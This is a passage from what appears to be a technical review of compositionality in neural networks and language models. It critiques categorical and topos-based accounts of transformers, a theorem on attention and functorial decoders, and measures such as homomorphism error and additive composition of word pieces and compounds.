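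Villani and McBurney place ReLU networks in a category of piecewise-linear functions and argue that transformers need a larger category, a topos. A topos resembles the category of sets and has, among other things, limits, colimits and an internal logic. The paper concludes that transformers are "higher-order reasoners". But whatever its weights are, attention uses its input to choose a function and then applies that function to the input, so a transformer with random weights belongs to the same topos. The topos has colimits because it is the free cocompletion of the smaller category, a standard construction that adds colimits and is unrelated to networks. Their existence does not imply that any vector inside a network acts as a colimit.

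Mahadevan, who wants to design new architectures, argues that transformers themselves form a topos. Each object in this category is the whole function a transformer computes. An arrow is a pair of maps, one between inputs and one between outputs, that makes a square commute. The argument that this category has colimits is that functions between sets have them, and transformers can approximate any continuous function on sequences. But approximating everything in a category is not enough to inherit its colimits. Among the real numbers in their usual order, the colimit of all fractions whose square is less than 2 is their least upper bound, √2. Fractions can approximate √2 as closely as one likes, but no fraction is the least upper bound of this set. Even a complete proof would be about combining whole networks, and would not show how the vectors for "red", "house" and "red house" relate inside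 one of them.

Bushelli and Pascoe (2026), in *Freedom Is All You Need*, take vector spaces as objects and ReLU networks as arrows, so chaining two arrows means feeding one network's output into the next. They use the unit ReLU(x − 2y) to show that these arrows do not preserve sums. The unit outputs 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 3), which sum to 1, but it outputs 0 for the sum of the inputs, (1, 3).

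This affects what counts as a colimit. With linear maps as arrows, the coproduct of two lines is a plane, because the values of a linear map on the two axes determine it everywhere. This isn't true of ReLU networks. For nonnegative inputs, one network can compute x + y and another can compute the larger of x and y. The two agree on both axes, but at (1, 1) they give 2 and 1. A coproduct requires exactly one arrow that matches the given values on the axes, so the plane is no longer the coproduct. Adding two vectors can therefore give a colimit when the arrows are linear maps but not when they are the network's own layers.

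Bushelli and Pascoe restore addition by replacing each network φ with an operator that turns a function f on the network's outputs into the function f ∘ φ on its inputs. This operator is linear for every continuous function φ, whether or not φ has been trained.

### Composition and attention

An architecture can also rule out structure. In *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, Sargsyan (2026) argues that no network with softmax attention can exactly satisfy two natural requirements for compositional behaviour.

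The networks are decoders that read a string of letters and draw a closed curve. On a torus, the surface of a doughnut, the letter a stands for a trip around the hole and b for a trip through it. Every curve starts and ends at the same base point, so two curves can join end to end, and ab means a followed by b. Two strings are equivalent if a continuous deformation within the surface turns one string's curve into the other's. On the torus, ab is equivalent to ba. On any surface, a followed by its reverse, a⁻¹, is equivalent to staying at the base point.

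Let T(w) be the curve that the decoder draws for the string w, and let ⊕ join two curves. The requirements are:

- Strict composition: T(w₁w₂) = T(w₁) ⊕ T(w₂) for all strings w₁ and w₂.
- Descent: T(w) = T(w′) whenever w and w′ are equivalent.

In Sargsyan's category of strings the only arrows are identities, so the content of calling T a functor lies in the first equation.

The theorem covers any decoder with at least one softmax attention layer that reads the whole string. Different letters must start with different vectors, while the feed-forward layers and the positional encoding can be anything. The surface must also allow at least two curves that are not equivalent. Sargsyan concludes that under these conditions no setting of the weights satisfies both requirements.

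The proof depends on how attention works. To the vector hᵢ at position i, an attention layer adds the weighted average

Σ_j α_ij V h_j, where α_ij = softmax_j(Q hᵢ · K h_j / √d)

Q, K and V are weight matrices and d is the width. K h_j is the key of position j, and V h_j is its value. The inner product gives each pair of positions a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1.

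Suppose that some decoder meets both requirements. Choose two different strings w₂ and w₂′ that are equivalent, such as aa⁻¹ and bb⁻¹, and put the same string w₁ in front of each. By descent, T(w₂) = T(w₂′). By strict composition,

T(w₁w₂) = T(w₁) ⊕ T(w₂) = T(w₁) ⊕ T(w₂′) = T(w₁w₂′)

The decoder must therefore draw the same curve for both long strings. But the positions in w₁ also attend to the letters that follow. These letters have different vectors in the two strings, so their keys and the weights α_ij differ. The vectors in w₁ then differ after the first attention layer, and the difference passes through the remaining layers to the output. The two curves therefore differ, which is a contradiction.

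For example, suppose Q is zero, so every position gets equal weight, and the values are 1 for a, 2 for a⁻¹, 3 for b and 4 for b⁻¹. If the first letter, w₁, is a and aa⁻¹ follows, attention adds (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 to its vector. If bb⁻¹ follows instead, attention adds (1 + 3 + 4)/3 = 8/3, although both endings cancel out.

The full proof in Sargsyan's appendix assumes that different letters get different vectors, but it states no condition on the value matrix V. It needs one, because if V is zero, attention adds nothing and the letters after w₁ have no effect on it. Different keys also do not guarantee different averages. Without positional encoding, following the first letter with ab or ba gives the same average, since (1 + 1 + 3)/3 and (1 + 3 + 1)/3 differ only in the order of their terms.

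Later layers can also erase a difference. If all the weights of the last layer are zero, the decoder can draw the same curve for every string, staying at the base point throughout. Joining two such curves gives another, so both requirements hold. This is the uninformative functor that sends everything to an identity, and it is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Sargsyan used the proof assistant Cubical Agda to check the abstract core of the argument, that a decoder cannot both join independent parts and let every part affect every other. The gaps are in the application to softmax, which the check does not cover.

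A more general version in another appendix avoids most of these problems. It requires only an alphabet of at least two letters and "generic" matrices Q, K and V, with no need for equivalent strings. "Generic" excludes special cases such as a zero matrix, which random initial weights almost never produce. Then changing a letter in w₂ changes the vectors in w₁, so w₁ alone does not determine its part of the result. Attention is meant to create this dependence, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the words around it.

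Sargsyan's alternative to attention is the transport decoder, which has a small network for each letter and joins the curves these networks produce. It satisfies strict composition for all weights. But going around the hole and then through it gives a different curve from doing the reverse, so T(ab) and T(ba) are not equal and descent fails. For this decoder, Sargsyan requires only that one curve can be continuously deformed into the other. The decoder would also fail the standard applied to attention.

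The theorem also does not rule out approximate composition. Sargsyan notes that training can make the influence of one part on another small but never zero, because softmax weights are always positive. On a real computer the weights can be zero, since 32-bit arithmetic rounds e⁻²⁰⁰ to zero. For strings longer than those in training, Sargsyan says composition may get worse gradually, suddenly or not at all. The paper's conclusion that attention-based architectures "cannot learn this structure" is therefore too strong.

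Most language models are also causal, so the output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. The outputs at the letters of w₁ therefore cannot depend on w₂, and the proof does not apply as written. A mirror-image argument works, because the outputs at the letters of w₂ can still depend on w₁.

More importantly for theories of meaning, the theorem is about outputs that consist of separate pieces, one for each part of the input. The internal representation of a phrase can be a single vector, and the rule that combines its parts can be any function of two vectors. The theorem allows the vector for "red house" to be close to the output of a fixed function of the vectors for "red" and "house". The distance between the "red house" vector and that output is the homomorphism error, which researchers can measure in a trained network.

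### Learning to draw loops

Sargsyan trained several decoders on strings of one or two letters and tested them on strings of up to ten. The training set for the torus had six strings (a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb), each with 1,000 slightly different curves. Sargsyan used the same strings for the wedge of two circles, a figure eight on which ab and ba are not equivalent. The third space was the Klein bottle, where going around b reverses the direction of a, so bab⁻¹ is equivalent to a⁻¹.

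The error measure was the Chamfer distance, which averages the squared distance from each point of one curve to the nearest point of the other. Sargsyan divided each curve into one segment per letter and averaged the error over the segments. The results for ten letters, over three training runs, were:

| Surface | Decoders that join separate curves | Other decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Torus | 0.77 to 0.80 | 1.54 to 2.09 |
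| Wedge of two circles | 0.054, with 100% of segments on the right circle | Transformer: 0.537, with 14% on the right circle. Recurrent network: 0.297, with 11% |
| Klein bottle, strings that use the relation | 0.82 with a learned relation, 1.52 without | Transformer: 2.26 |

Size does not explain the gap on the torus, because the transformers had 585,000 parameters and the transport decoder had 170,000. But the joining decoders there received only the number of times each letter occurred, and in the longer test strings every a came before every b. The torus results therefore provide little evidence about word order.

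The wedge has the largest gap and is the hardest result to interpret. The transformer put only 33 per cent of segments on the right circle even for two-letter strings. These were in its training set, and a transformer can memorise six strings, so this was not a failure to generalise. The likely cause is the training objective, which was also the Chamfer distance. This measure ignores the order of the points, and ab and ba cover the same two circles, so a decoder that draws the circles in the wrong order gets almost the same training score. The transformer's Chamfer distance was close to the transport decoder's (0.0030 against 0.0023), but its segment-by-segment error for two-letter strings was much larger (0.152 against 0.002).

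The transport decoder needs no feedback about order, because its design places one curve per letter in sequence. When Sargsyan retrained the transformer for twice as many rounds, its error at ten letters fell only from 0.537 to 0.491. Sargsyan concluded that the architecture causes the gap, but the training objective ignores order, so more training does not reward a network for learning it. A fairer test would train every decoder segment by segment.

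For the Klein bottle, Sargsyan gave one joining decoder an extra network that learns a deformation between the two sides of the relation. This cut the error from 1.52 to 0.82 on strings that use the relation and barely changed it on other strings (0.84 to 0.82), so the improvement appears where the theory predicts. However, Sargsyan supplied the relation, and the network learned only the deformation.

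The torus experiments also suggest a way to recognise structure that comes from the architecture. Sargsyan compared the curves for ab and ba point by point. For the decoders that receive only letter counts, the difference was exactly zero in every run. For a transformer with positional encodings derived from the structure of the torus, the difference averaged 1.54, with a standard deviation of 1.39 across runs. An equation that holds to the last digit in every training run probably comes from the architecture, since learned regularities are usually approximate and vary from run to run.

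### DisCoCirc models that answer questions

The transport decoder satisfies strict composition before training starts, when the shapes of its curves are still arbitrary. Hajij, Bastian and colleagues also build categorical structure into networks, for data such as images, graphs and meshes. Their family of networks is named after the copresheaf, a functor that assigns a set to each object of a category. DisCoCirc, the successor to DisCoCat, does the same for language. It represents a story as a circuit in which people, places and things are wires and verbs are boxes that act on them. The grammar determines how the boxes connect, and a functor assigns a computation to each box.

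Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, distinguishes two ways for a model to be compositional. A model is syntactically compositional if it calculates its answers from the parts of the circuit, and semantically compositional if its answers merely match those of a model that does. DisCoCirc models are syntactically compositional by construction. An ordinary language model might be semantically compositional, but a researcher would have to find the parts.

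Duneau compared two kinds of DisCoCirc model. In one, each box is a small quantum circuit, simulated on an ordinary computer, and parallel wires combine by the tensor product. In the other, each box is a small neural network, and parallel wires combine by placing their vectors side by side. Both kinds of model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a person was in a place, based on short stories such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk."

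The score combines the accuracy on the training set, acc_A, with the accuracy on a test set that requires some form of generalisation, acc_B:

score = (1 − 2 × max(0, acc_A − acc_B)) × acc_A

A model with an accuracy of 0.95 in training and 0.75 in testing scores (1 − 0.4) × 0.95 = 0.57. Duneau considered five aspects of compositionality:

| Aspect | What it requires | Quantum circuits | Neural networks |
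|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Handling new combinations of known words | Above 0.6 | At most 0.5 |
| Productivity | Handling longer stories | About 0.52 | About 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | Giving the same answer when synonyms replace words | About 0.65 | About 0.65 |
| Overgeneralisation | Applying the rule even to training examples with wrong labels | Yes, with up to 30% wrong labels | No clear trend |
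| Localism | Giving a part the same meaning in every context | Built in, not measured | Built in, not measured |

A model that guesses on both sets has an accuracy of 0.5 on each and also scores 0.5. A productivity score of 0.52 is close to that, even though the models answered 70 to 80 per cent of the test questions correctly. Duneau also reports these scores for only one selected model per architecture and task, so the gap in systematicity is weak evidence that quantum circuits generalise better.

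The neural models' poor systematicity matters more here, because Sargsyan equates compositional generalisation with being a functor of the right kind. Both of Duneau's designs are functors, yet the nonlinear neural model did no better than guessing on new combinations. A functor fixes how the boxes connect, but whether the box for "moved" works for people and places that did not appear together in training depends on what the box has learned.

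Because the parts are explicit, Duneau could examine what one of the quantum models had learned. The model was poor at telling who had entered a room. When someone else had been in the place in question, it often answered incorrectly, usually with "yes". Duneau concludes that it had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?" Longer stories mention more people in the same place, which helps explain why the model's accuracy fell as the stories grew.

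## Testing whether a whole is determined by its parts

Unlike a DisCoCirc model, an ordinary language model has no separate box for "red" or for "house". To find out whether its vector for "red house" depends on those two words in a regular way, a researcher has to decide which vectors count as the parts and which operation might combine them. The usual procedure has four steps:

- Choose expressions that divide clearly into parts, such as all combinations of 25 adjectives with 25 nouns.
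- Run the network on every word and every phrase, and save the vectors from the same layer.
- Set some phrases aside and fit a combining operator on the rest. The operator is a function that takes the vectors of two parts and returns a predicted vector for the whole. If "red house" is set aside, "red car" and "big house" should stay in, so that the operator has met both words.
- Predict the vectors of the phrases set aside and measure how far they are from the actual ones. Then repeat the procedure with the phrases shuffled, as a null comparison.

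### Homomorphism error

A homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation. The logarithm is a familiar example, because log(xy) = log x + log y. In a language model, the map v takes an expression to its vector. If ab is the expression made from a and b, and ⋆ is the combining operator, v is a homomorphism when v(ab) = v(a) ⋆ v(b) for every a and b. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models*, call the average departure from this equation the homomorphism error:

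HE = average over pairs (a, b) of d(v(ab), v(a) ⋆ v(b))

Here d is a distance, such as the squared difference between the two vectors averaged over their coordinates.

The error has little meaning unless the researcher restricts the operator. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) proves that if no two expressions have the same division into parts, some operator always gives an error of zero. This operator works like a lookup table that pairs the vectors of "red" and "house" with the vector of "red house". The table needs different words to have different vectors. Transformers meet this condition, because *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that they map different texts to different sequences of vectors. So the vectors of the parts always determine the vector of the whole in the weakest sense.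 The test is informative only if it checks whether a simple operator fitted on some expressions also works for others.

Andreas's own measure, the tree reconstruction error, is similar to homomorphism error, but it searches for the part vectors instead of reading them from the network. It finds the part vectors that, once combined, come closest to the network's vectors for the wholes, and the error is the remaining distance. In one experiment, the wholes were two-word English compounds and the operator that combined the parts was addition. "Application form" and "polo shirt" were among the compounds with the lowest error, and "lip service" and "nest egg" were among those with the highest. The correlation between the error and people's ratings of how far each compound's meaning follows from its words was −0.34, which is in the right direction but weak. *Are Representations Built from the Ground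 Up?* (2022) reads the part vectors from the model and fits the operator, as An and Du later did.

A low error can also come from a network that represents almost nothing. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker is given two objects, such as a red circle and a blue triangle, and sends a short code to a listener, which has to name them. Codes with a low reconstruction error more often came from pairs that played badly. Many of these codes were trivial. For instance, some speakers sent the same message for every input, and a constant message is easy to predict from any parts. Such a code is a version of the functor that sends everything to one place. Good play also did not require a low error. Two of the codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96, yet their listeners scored almost the same on new objects (0.61 and 0.59).

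One early remedy was to divide the error for the images' real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones, as *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019), a study of image recognition, does. A network that sends every image to the same vector then no longer scores well, because its error is just as low for the random attributes.

### Small transformers on artificial commands

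In an expanded version of their paper, *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), An and Du tested whether homomorphism error predicts how well a model handles new expressions. They trained transformers of width 128 from scratch on commands modelled on SCAN, an earlier artificial dataset. The commands contain primitives such as "jump" and "walk", modifiers such as "twice" and "thrice", and connectors such as "then". The correct output for "jump twice then walk" is "jump jump walk".

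The test commands had 5 to 12 primitives, more than any command in training. An and Du measured modifier error, for phrases like "jump twice", and sequence error, for two segments joined by a connector. For each, they fitted three operators (a linear map, a bilinear map and a small multilayer perceptron) and averaged the results.

| Change in training | Accuracy on longer commands | Modifier error |
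|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 layers | About 40–60%, with little effect of depth | Stable to within about 0.001 |
| Commands with one primitive only | 35–47% | 0.015–0.018 |
| Commands with up to two, three or four primitives | 40–60% | 0.005–0.007 |
| No noise words | About 47% on average | About 0.002 |
| 15 noise words | About 42% on average | About 0.012 |

The models trained on single primitives unsurprisingly did worst on commands full of connectors, because their training data contained no connectors. In the noise experiment, An and Du inserted meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar" at random places in the training commands (for example, "foo jump bar thrice then look baz") and left the test commands clean. As they raised the number of noise words from 0 to 15, the modifier error rose and accuracy fell, while the sequence error hardly moved. In a curve fitted to the averages at each noise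 level, the modifier error accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73).

That variation was only about five percentage points, and a quadratic or cubic curve has some flexibility to fit 16 averages even by chance. The noise also affected both the modifier error and accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily as An and Du added noise words, so the number of noise words might predict accuracy just as well as the modifier error does. The evidence would be more convincing if, among models trained with the same amount of noise, those with lower errors were more accurate.

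An and Du's second experiment comes closer to this. They trained further models with an extra term in the training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (average modifier error at layers 2 and 4)

λ sets the weight of the extra term. An and Du compared each model with one that had the same random seed and noise but no extra term. With the term, the modifier error was lower (p = 0.00011), as was the sequence error (p = 0.001), and accuracy on the longer commands was higher (p = 0.023). They conclude that enforcing an approximate homomorphism causes better generalisation.

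### An average that passes in any network

The conclusion depends on how An and Du obtain the vector of the whole. They run the network on a command, take its vectors at "jump" and at "twice", and define the vector of "jump twice" as the average of the two:

v(jump twice) = ½ (v(jump) + v(twice))

Suppose the vector at "jump" is (2, 0) and the vector at "twice" is (0, 4). Then the vector of the whole is their average, (1, 2). An operator that receives both parts can predict the whole perfectly by averaging them, and it can do the same for every other phrase, regardless of what the network has learned. With random weights, the two vectors might be (7, −1) and (3, 5), the whole would be (5, 2), and averaging would again give an error of zero.

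The sequence error has this problem, because An and Du define the whole as the average of two segments, and the operator receives both. The linear operator can average exactly and the multilayer perceptron can come close, but a bilinear map made only of products cannot. Any remaining error therefore reflects the limits of the operators and the fitting, and the size of the vectors. This may be why the sequence error barely changed with the noise.

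The extra training term has the same problem, because the multilayer perceptron receives the vectors of both the primitive and the modifier. It could learn to average them without the network's representations changing. Even if the network did change, it might not have become more compositional. Halving all the vectors, for example, divides the squared error by four without changing any relation between them. The gain in accuracy may be real, but it could come from a general effect of the extra term, such as smaller or less varied activations. An and Du could check this by training with the same term on mismatched pairs of words, or by reporting the error as a fraction of the vectors' variance.

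The formula for the modifier error instead has one operator for each modifier, and this operator receives only the primitive's vector, so it cannot average the two vectors. (One of the three operators is bilinear and needs two inputs, so it is unclear how far the reported numbers follow the formula.) But when the whole is defined as an average, this version does not test composition either. Half of the whole is the primitive's vector, which the operator is given, so it only has to predict the modifier's vector.

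Suppose that noise words change the vector at "twice" from (0, 4) in one command to (0, 8) in another, while "jump" stays at (2, 0). The wholes are then (1, 2) and (1, 4). The operator receives the same input both times, so its best prediction is (1, 3), which is off by 1 in each case. In general, the smallest possible squared error is a quarter of the variance in the modifier's vector that the primitive's vector does not predict. The modifier error therefore measures how much the surrounding text changes the vector at "twice", so we would expect noise words to raise it. This could still matter for generalisation, because a model that represents "twice" similarly in every context should generalise better to new commands. But the R² of 0.73 would then be a result about stability across contexts, and it does not show that the network combines parts into wholes.

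None of this affects the general definition of homomorphism error, provided that the vector of the whole comes from a reading of its own.

### Word pieces and compound words in large models

A language model's vocabulary often contains both a word and its pieces, so the model can process them separately. For example, "limit", "li" and "mit" can each be a single token. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested 3,432 such words in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each model on the word and on each piece separately, then combined the vectors of the pieces. They used 2,745 of the words to fit a rotation from the combined vectors to the whole-word vectors. For the other 687, they counted how often the whole-word vector nearest to the rotated vector was the right one.

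Addition did better than multiplication or taking the absolute difference in every model, but how well it worked varied widely between models. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, addition worked well through all the layers. In Falcon and Qwen 2.5, it worked in the early layers and then declined. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately well for the initial token vectors but stopped working almost immediately after that. Versions of the models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) showed the same pattern, so the differences come from the main training.

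Adding the pieces' vectors also worked in Llama's middle layers when Peng and colleagues fed both pieces to the model together. This is weaker evidence of composition, because attention lets the vector at "mit" take in information from "li". That vector may already represent the whole word, so the sum would only have to preserve it.

Addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" or "hotpot", than for words like "limit", as one would expect if it reflects meaning. But it also worked to some extent for words like "limit", even though "li" and "mit" contribute nothing to that word's meaning, so part of the regularity must concern spelling.

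Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested 8,956 compound words, such as "bookstore", "toothache" and "hamstring", on three current embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and on the older model BERT. They compared six operators for predicting a compound's vector from the vectors of its parts, including addition, multiplication of matching coordinates, a multilayer perceptron, and ridge regression, which fits a linear map while keeping its coefficients small. They scored each prediction by its cosine similarity with the compound's actual vector. This similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The separation score in the table compares these similarities with those between random pairs of compounds. It runs from 0, for no difference between the two distributions,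 to 1.

| Model | Addition: similarity | Addition: separation | Ridge regression: similarity | Ridge regression: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

In the three current models, addition separates real compounds from random pairs almost as well as any other operator, although it has no adjustable parameters. Its average similarity is 0.772, compared with 0.868 for ridge regression. Only multiplication fails completely. BERT's similarities are among the highest in the table, but random pairs of compounds also have similar vectors in BERT, so a high similarity means little without the null comparison.

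But the random pairs are an easy baseline to beat. "Bookstore" shares letters, and probably tokens, with "book" and "store", while "hamstring" and "turtleneck" have little in common. A harder comparison would test whether "book" plus "store" comes closer to "bookstore" than "toy" plus "store" does.

Excluding a compound from the operator's training data does not exclude it from a large model's, which certainly included "bookstore". Nagar and colleagues therefore also invented 10,000 compounds, including "zoodough" and "hemnut". Addition did as well on these as on real compounds (0.862 against 0.854 in the Mistral model). Nagar and colleagues infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from training. The experiment does not support this, because training still shaped the vectors for "zoo" and "dough" and how the model processes them. Separating the effects of architecture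 and training would require testing an untrained model.

The result also raises doubt about whether addition captures meaning. A model has no information about "zoodough" beyond its pieces, so the word's vector should resemble their sum. But the meaning of "hamstring" can't be worked out from "ham" and "string". If addition predicts real and invented compounds equally well, its success may mostly reflect how the model processes any two adjacent pieces.

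Nagar and colleagues also tried phrases such as "red ball", whose meaning does follow from the words. In the Google and Mistral models, the vector for "red ball" was closest to the vector for "red-colored ball", followed by the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball". The vectors for "ball is red-colored" and for each word alone were farther away. In the OpenAI model, the sum was not clearly closer than the longer paraphrases.

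Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, included an untrained network. Their data were 2,458 sentences from dialogues, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark has the labels location, theatre name and genre. There were 90 combinations of labels, and Guo and colleagues averaged the sentence vectors for each. They then left out one combination, estimated a vector for each concept from the other 89, and added the vectors for the omitted combination's concepts to predict its average. In SBERT, a version of BERT adapted to sentences, the predicted and actual averages had a similarity of 0.78, against 0.49 when they shuffled the labels. The correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59 per cent of the time, against 4 per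 cent with shuffled labels.

In a BERT model with random weights, the similarity was 0.9884 with the real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones. The sentence vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, so any prediction was close to any result. After 20,000 training steps, both scores were lower, but the gap between them had grown, with 0.879 for real labels and 0.772 for shuffled ones. After two million steps, the gap was smaller, at 0.954 and 0.909. Guo and colleagues report that additive structure grows with training, but measured by this gap, it was greatest at the first checkpoint, after 20,000 steps.

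The retrieval results are harder to attribute to training. The correct combination was among the five nearest 44 per cent of the time in the untrained model and 48 per cent of the time after two million training steps. Five random guesses out of 90 would succeed less than 6 per cent of the time. Sentences with the same labels often share words, and a network with random weights still preserves some information about which words a sentence contains. Much of a good additive score can therefore come from the words themselves and the way a transformer adds up vectors.

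### Behaviour and representation

A model can answer correctly without having the right internal structure, and vice versa. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) calls a model behaviourally systematic if it handles new combinations of familiar parts correctly, and representationally systematic if its internal representations are built from reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most tests meant to address it measure only behaviour.

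Behaviour can mislead because a model can pass a badly designed test with a shortcut or fail for irrelevant reasons. In COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, other researchers removed redundant symbols and changed how the formulas label their variables. The meanings stayed the same, but the same kinds of model did much better on new sentence structures. Vegner and colleagues also describe a transformer trained on a task with recombined hidden variables. A probe could recover the variables from its activations, but the model did not use them on unfamiliar combinations and gave wrong answers.

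Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared behaviour and representation in the same 12 models. They used three tests of what follows from an adjective and a noun:

- AddOne asks whether one sentence follows from another that has an extra adjective. "The runner set a new record" implies "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply "The thief was arrested".
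- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader noun. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb asks which of two compounds is closer to a noun. A trenchcoat is a coat and a turncoat is not.

The answers varied widely between versions of the same model. On AddOne, Llama 2 scored 78 before instruction tuning and 18 after. On CompComb, the smaller Gemma 2 was right 77 per cent of the time and the larger one 45 per cent. For the internal test on AddOne and PLANE, Dhar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the correct answer from the model's activations. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". The internal scores were above chance in all the models and changed little with size or instruction tuning. They conclude that the models reliably represent compositional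 structure, but that their answers do not reliably reflect it.

Both halves of this comparison are open to doubt. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE. Under weighted F1, the scoring rule Dhar and colleagues use, a model gets this score if it gives the same answer to every question and half of the correct answers are yes. Three models from different families also share a score of 78.49 on AddOne, which suggests that they too gave the same answer throughout. A fall from 78 to 18 may therefore mean that a model switched its default answer, not that it lost an ability.

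Unlike the prompted models, the classifiers were trained on the tasks, with 4,481 examples for AddOne and 60,012 for PLANE. With that many examples, a classifier can learn which adjectives usually cancel an implication, and then it needs the activations only to identify the adjective. Peng and colleagues' classifier used the summed vectors of a word's pieces to tell words with meaningful parts from words without them. It succeeded in every model, even the Llama models, where the sums bore little resemblance to the vectors of the whole words. Neither kind of classifier tests whether v(ab) equals v(a) ⋆ v(b). Dhar and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the models use the information the classifiers find.

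### Why a good fit falls short of a functor

A homomorphism is a functor under certain conditions. Commands can be treated as the arrows of a category with a single object, where chaining means joining two commands with "then". Vectors would be the arrows of a second single-object category, where chaining means applying ⋆. A functor from the first category to the second must satisfy v(ab) = v(a) ⋆ v(b), and homomorphism error measures departures from this equation. But the vectors form a category only if ⋆ is associative and has an identity, and a test on pairs does not check for either property.

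Averaging, the operator with a perfect score on An and Du's sequence test, cannot be the composition of any category because it is not associative. Let three commands have the vectors (2, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 0). Averaging the first two gives (1, 2), and averaging that with the third gives (2.5, 1). If we start with the last two, we get (2, 2), and averaging the first vector with that gives (2, 1) instead.

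Addition meets the conditions, with the zero vector as the identity. However, it gives the same result in either order, so it predicts one vector for both "jump then walk" and "walk then jump", and another for both "housework" and "workhouse". A functor may merge things in this way, but this one would lose the difference between John loving Mary and Mary loving John, which Phillips's theory and DisCoCat are meant to explain. Andreas used addition for simple compounds, but switched to an operator that treats its two inputs differently for the game with two objects, because a sum can't represent which colour belongs to which shape.

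A functor must also use the same operator at every level of nesting. For "jump twice then walk", the predicted vector of "jump twice" must be an input to the operator for "then", and the final prediction must still match the network's vector for the whole command. Andreas's measure has this property because it builds the prediction for a nested expression from the predictions for its parts. An and Du's measure takes fresh vectors from the network for each pair, so errors can't accumulate. A simple extension would be to fit the operator on two-part expressions and apply it repeatedly, without refitting, to expressions with three or four parts.

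The last difference is that the arrows in the one-object category are the expressions themselves, while in a category of concepts they are relations from one concept to another, such as "has as mother" from Ana to Dora. A perfect score on "red house" would not show whether the network has a map for any such relation, or whether two of these maps compose.

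## Testing whether chains of relations compose

A functor must preserve chains of relations, so F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). For a network's vectors, applying the map for "has as mother" twice should therefore give the same result as applying the map for "has as maternal grandmother" once.

### Comparing two routes

A relation map is a fitted function that takes the vector of one item to the vector of a related item. Testing a chain of two relations requires three maps. For example, a researcher fits one map from books to their authors (f), one from authors to their birth years (g), and one directly from books to their authors' birth years. The researcher leaves some books and their authors out of all three fits. For each of these books, the researcher then applies f followed by g and compares the result with the output of the direct map.

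Suppose that each item has a single number instead of a vector, and that the fitted maps are f(x) = 2x + 1 and g(y) = y − 3. Their composite is g(f(x)) = (2x + 1) − 3 = 2x − 2. The direct map, fitted separately, is 2.1x − 1.8. For two unseen items, the results are:

| x | f(x) | g(f(x)) | Direct map | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

To judge whether these gaps are small, the researcher can compare them with how much the direct map changes when it is fitted to a different sample. If the second fit gives 1.95x − 1.9, the two direct maps differ by 0.25 at x = 1 and by 0.55 at x = 3. The composite is then about as close to the first direct map as the second direct map is, which is as good as one could expect.

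The researcher should also try a wrong chain, with the map for an unrelated relation in place of g. If that map is 10 − y, the gaps are 6.7 and 1.5, and the right chain, with gaps of 0.3 and 0.5, is clearly better. But if it is y − 2.6, both gaps are 0.1, so the wrong chain fits better and the right chain's gaps are no evidence of composition.

Both routes must also end near the correct vector, because the gap is always zero if g and the direct map send everything to the same point, which is the uninformative functor again. If f and g were both exact on unseen items, their composite would be exact too. The test is informative because fitted maps make errors, and g can magnify the errors of f. For example, if g(y) = 5y − 3, an error of 0.2 in f(x) becomes an error of 1.

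### Word analogies

The best-known early evidence for relation maps was the word analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) describes two earlier ways of representing relations. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton used matrices in 2001, and in 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector, or offset, could represent relations such as male to female and country to capital.

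An analogy can be drawn as a square, with one route from "man" to "woman" to "queen" and another from "man" to "king" to "queen". The square commutes if both routes end at the same vector. Adding offsets always commutes, because the order of vector addition doesn't matter. However, the offset from "man" to "king" may not lead from "woman" to "queen".

Analogies have known flaws as evidence. The usual scoring rule excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, and without this rule the nearest word is often "king" itself. Later work also found that offsets capture inflections such as plurals better than derived words, and encyclopedic facts better than relations such as part and whole.

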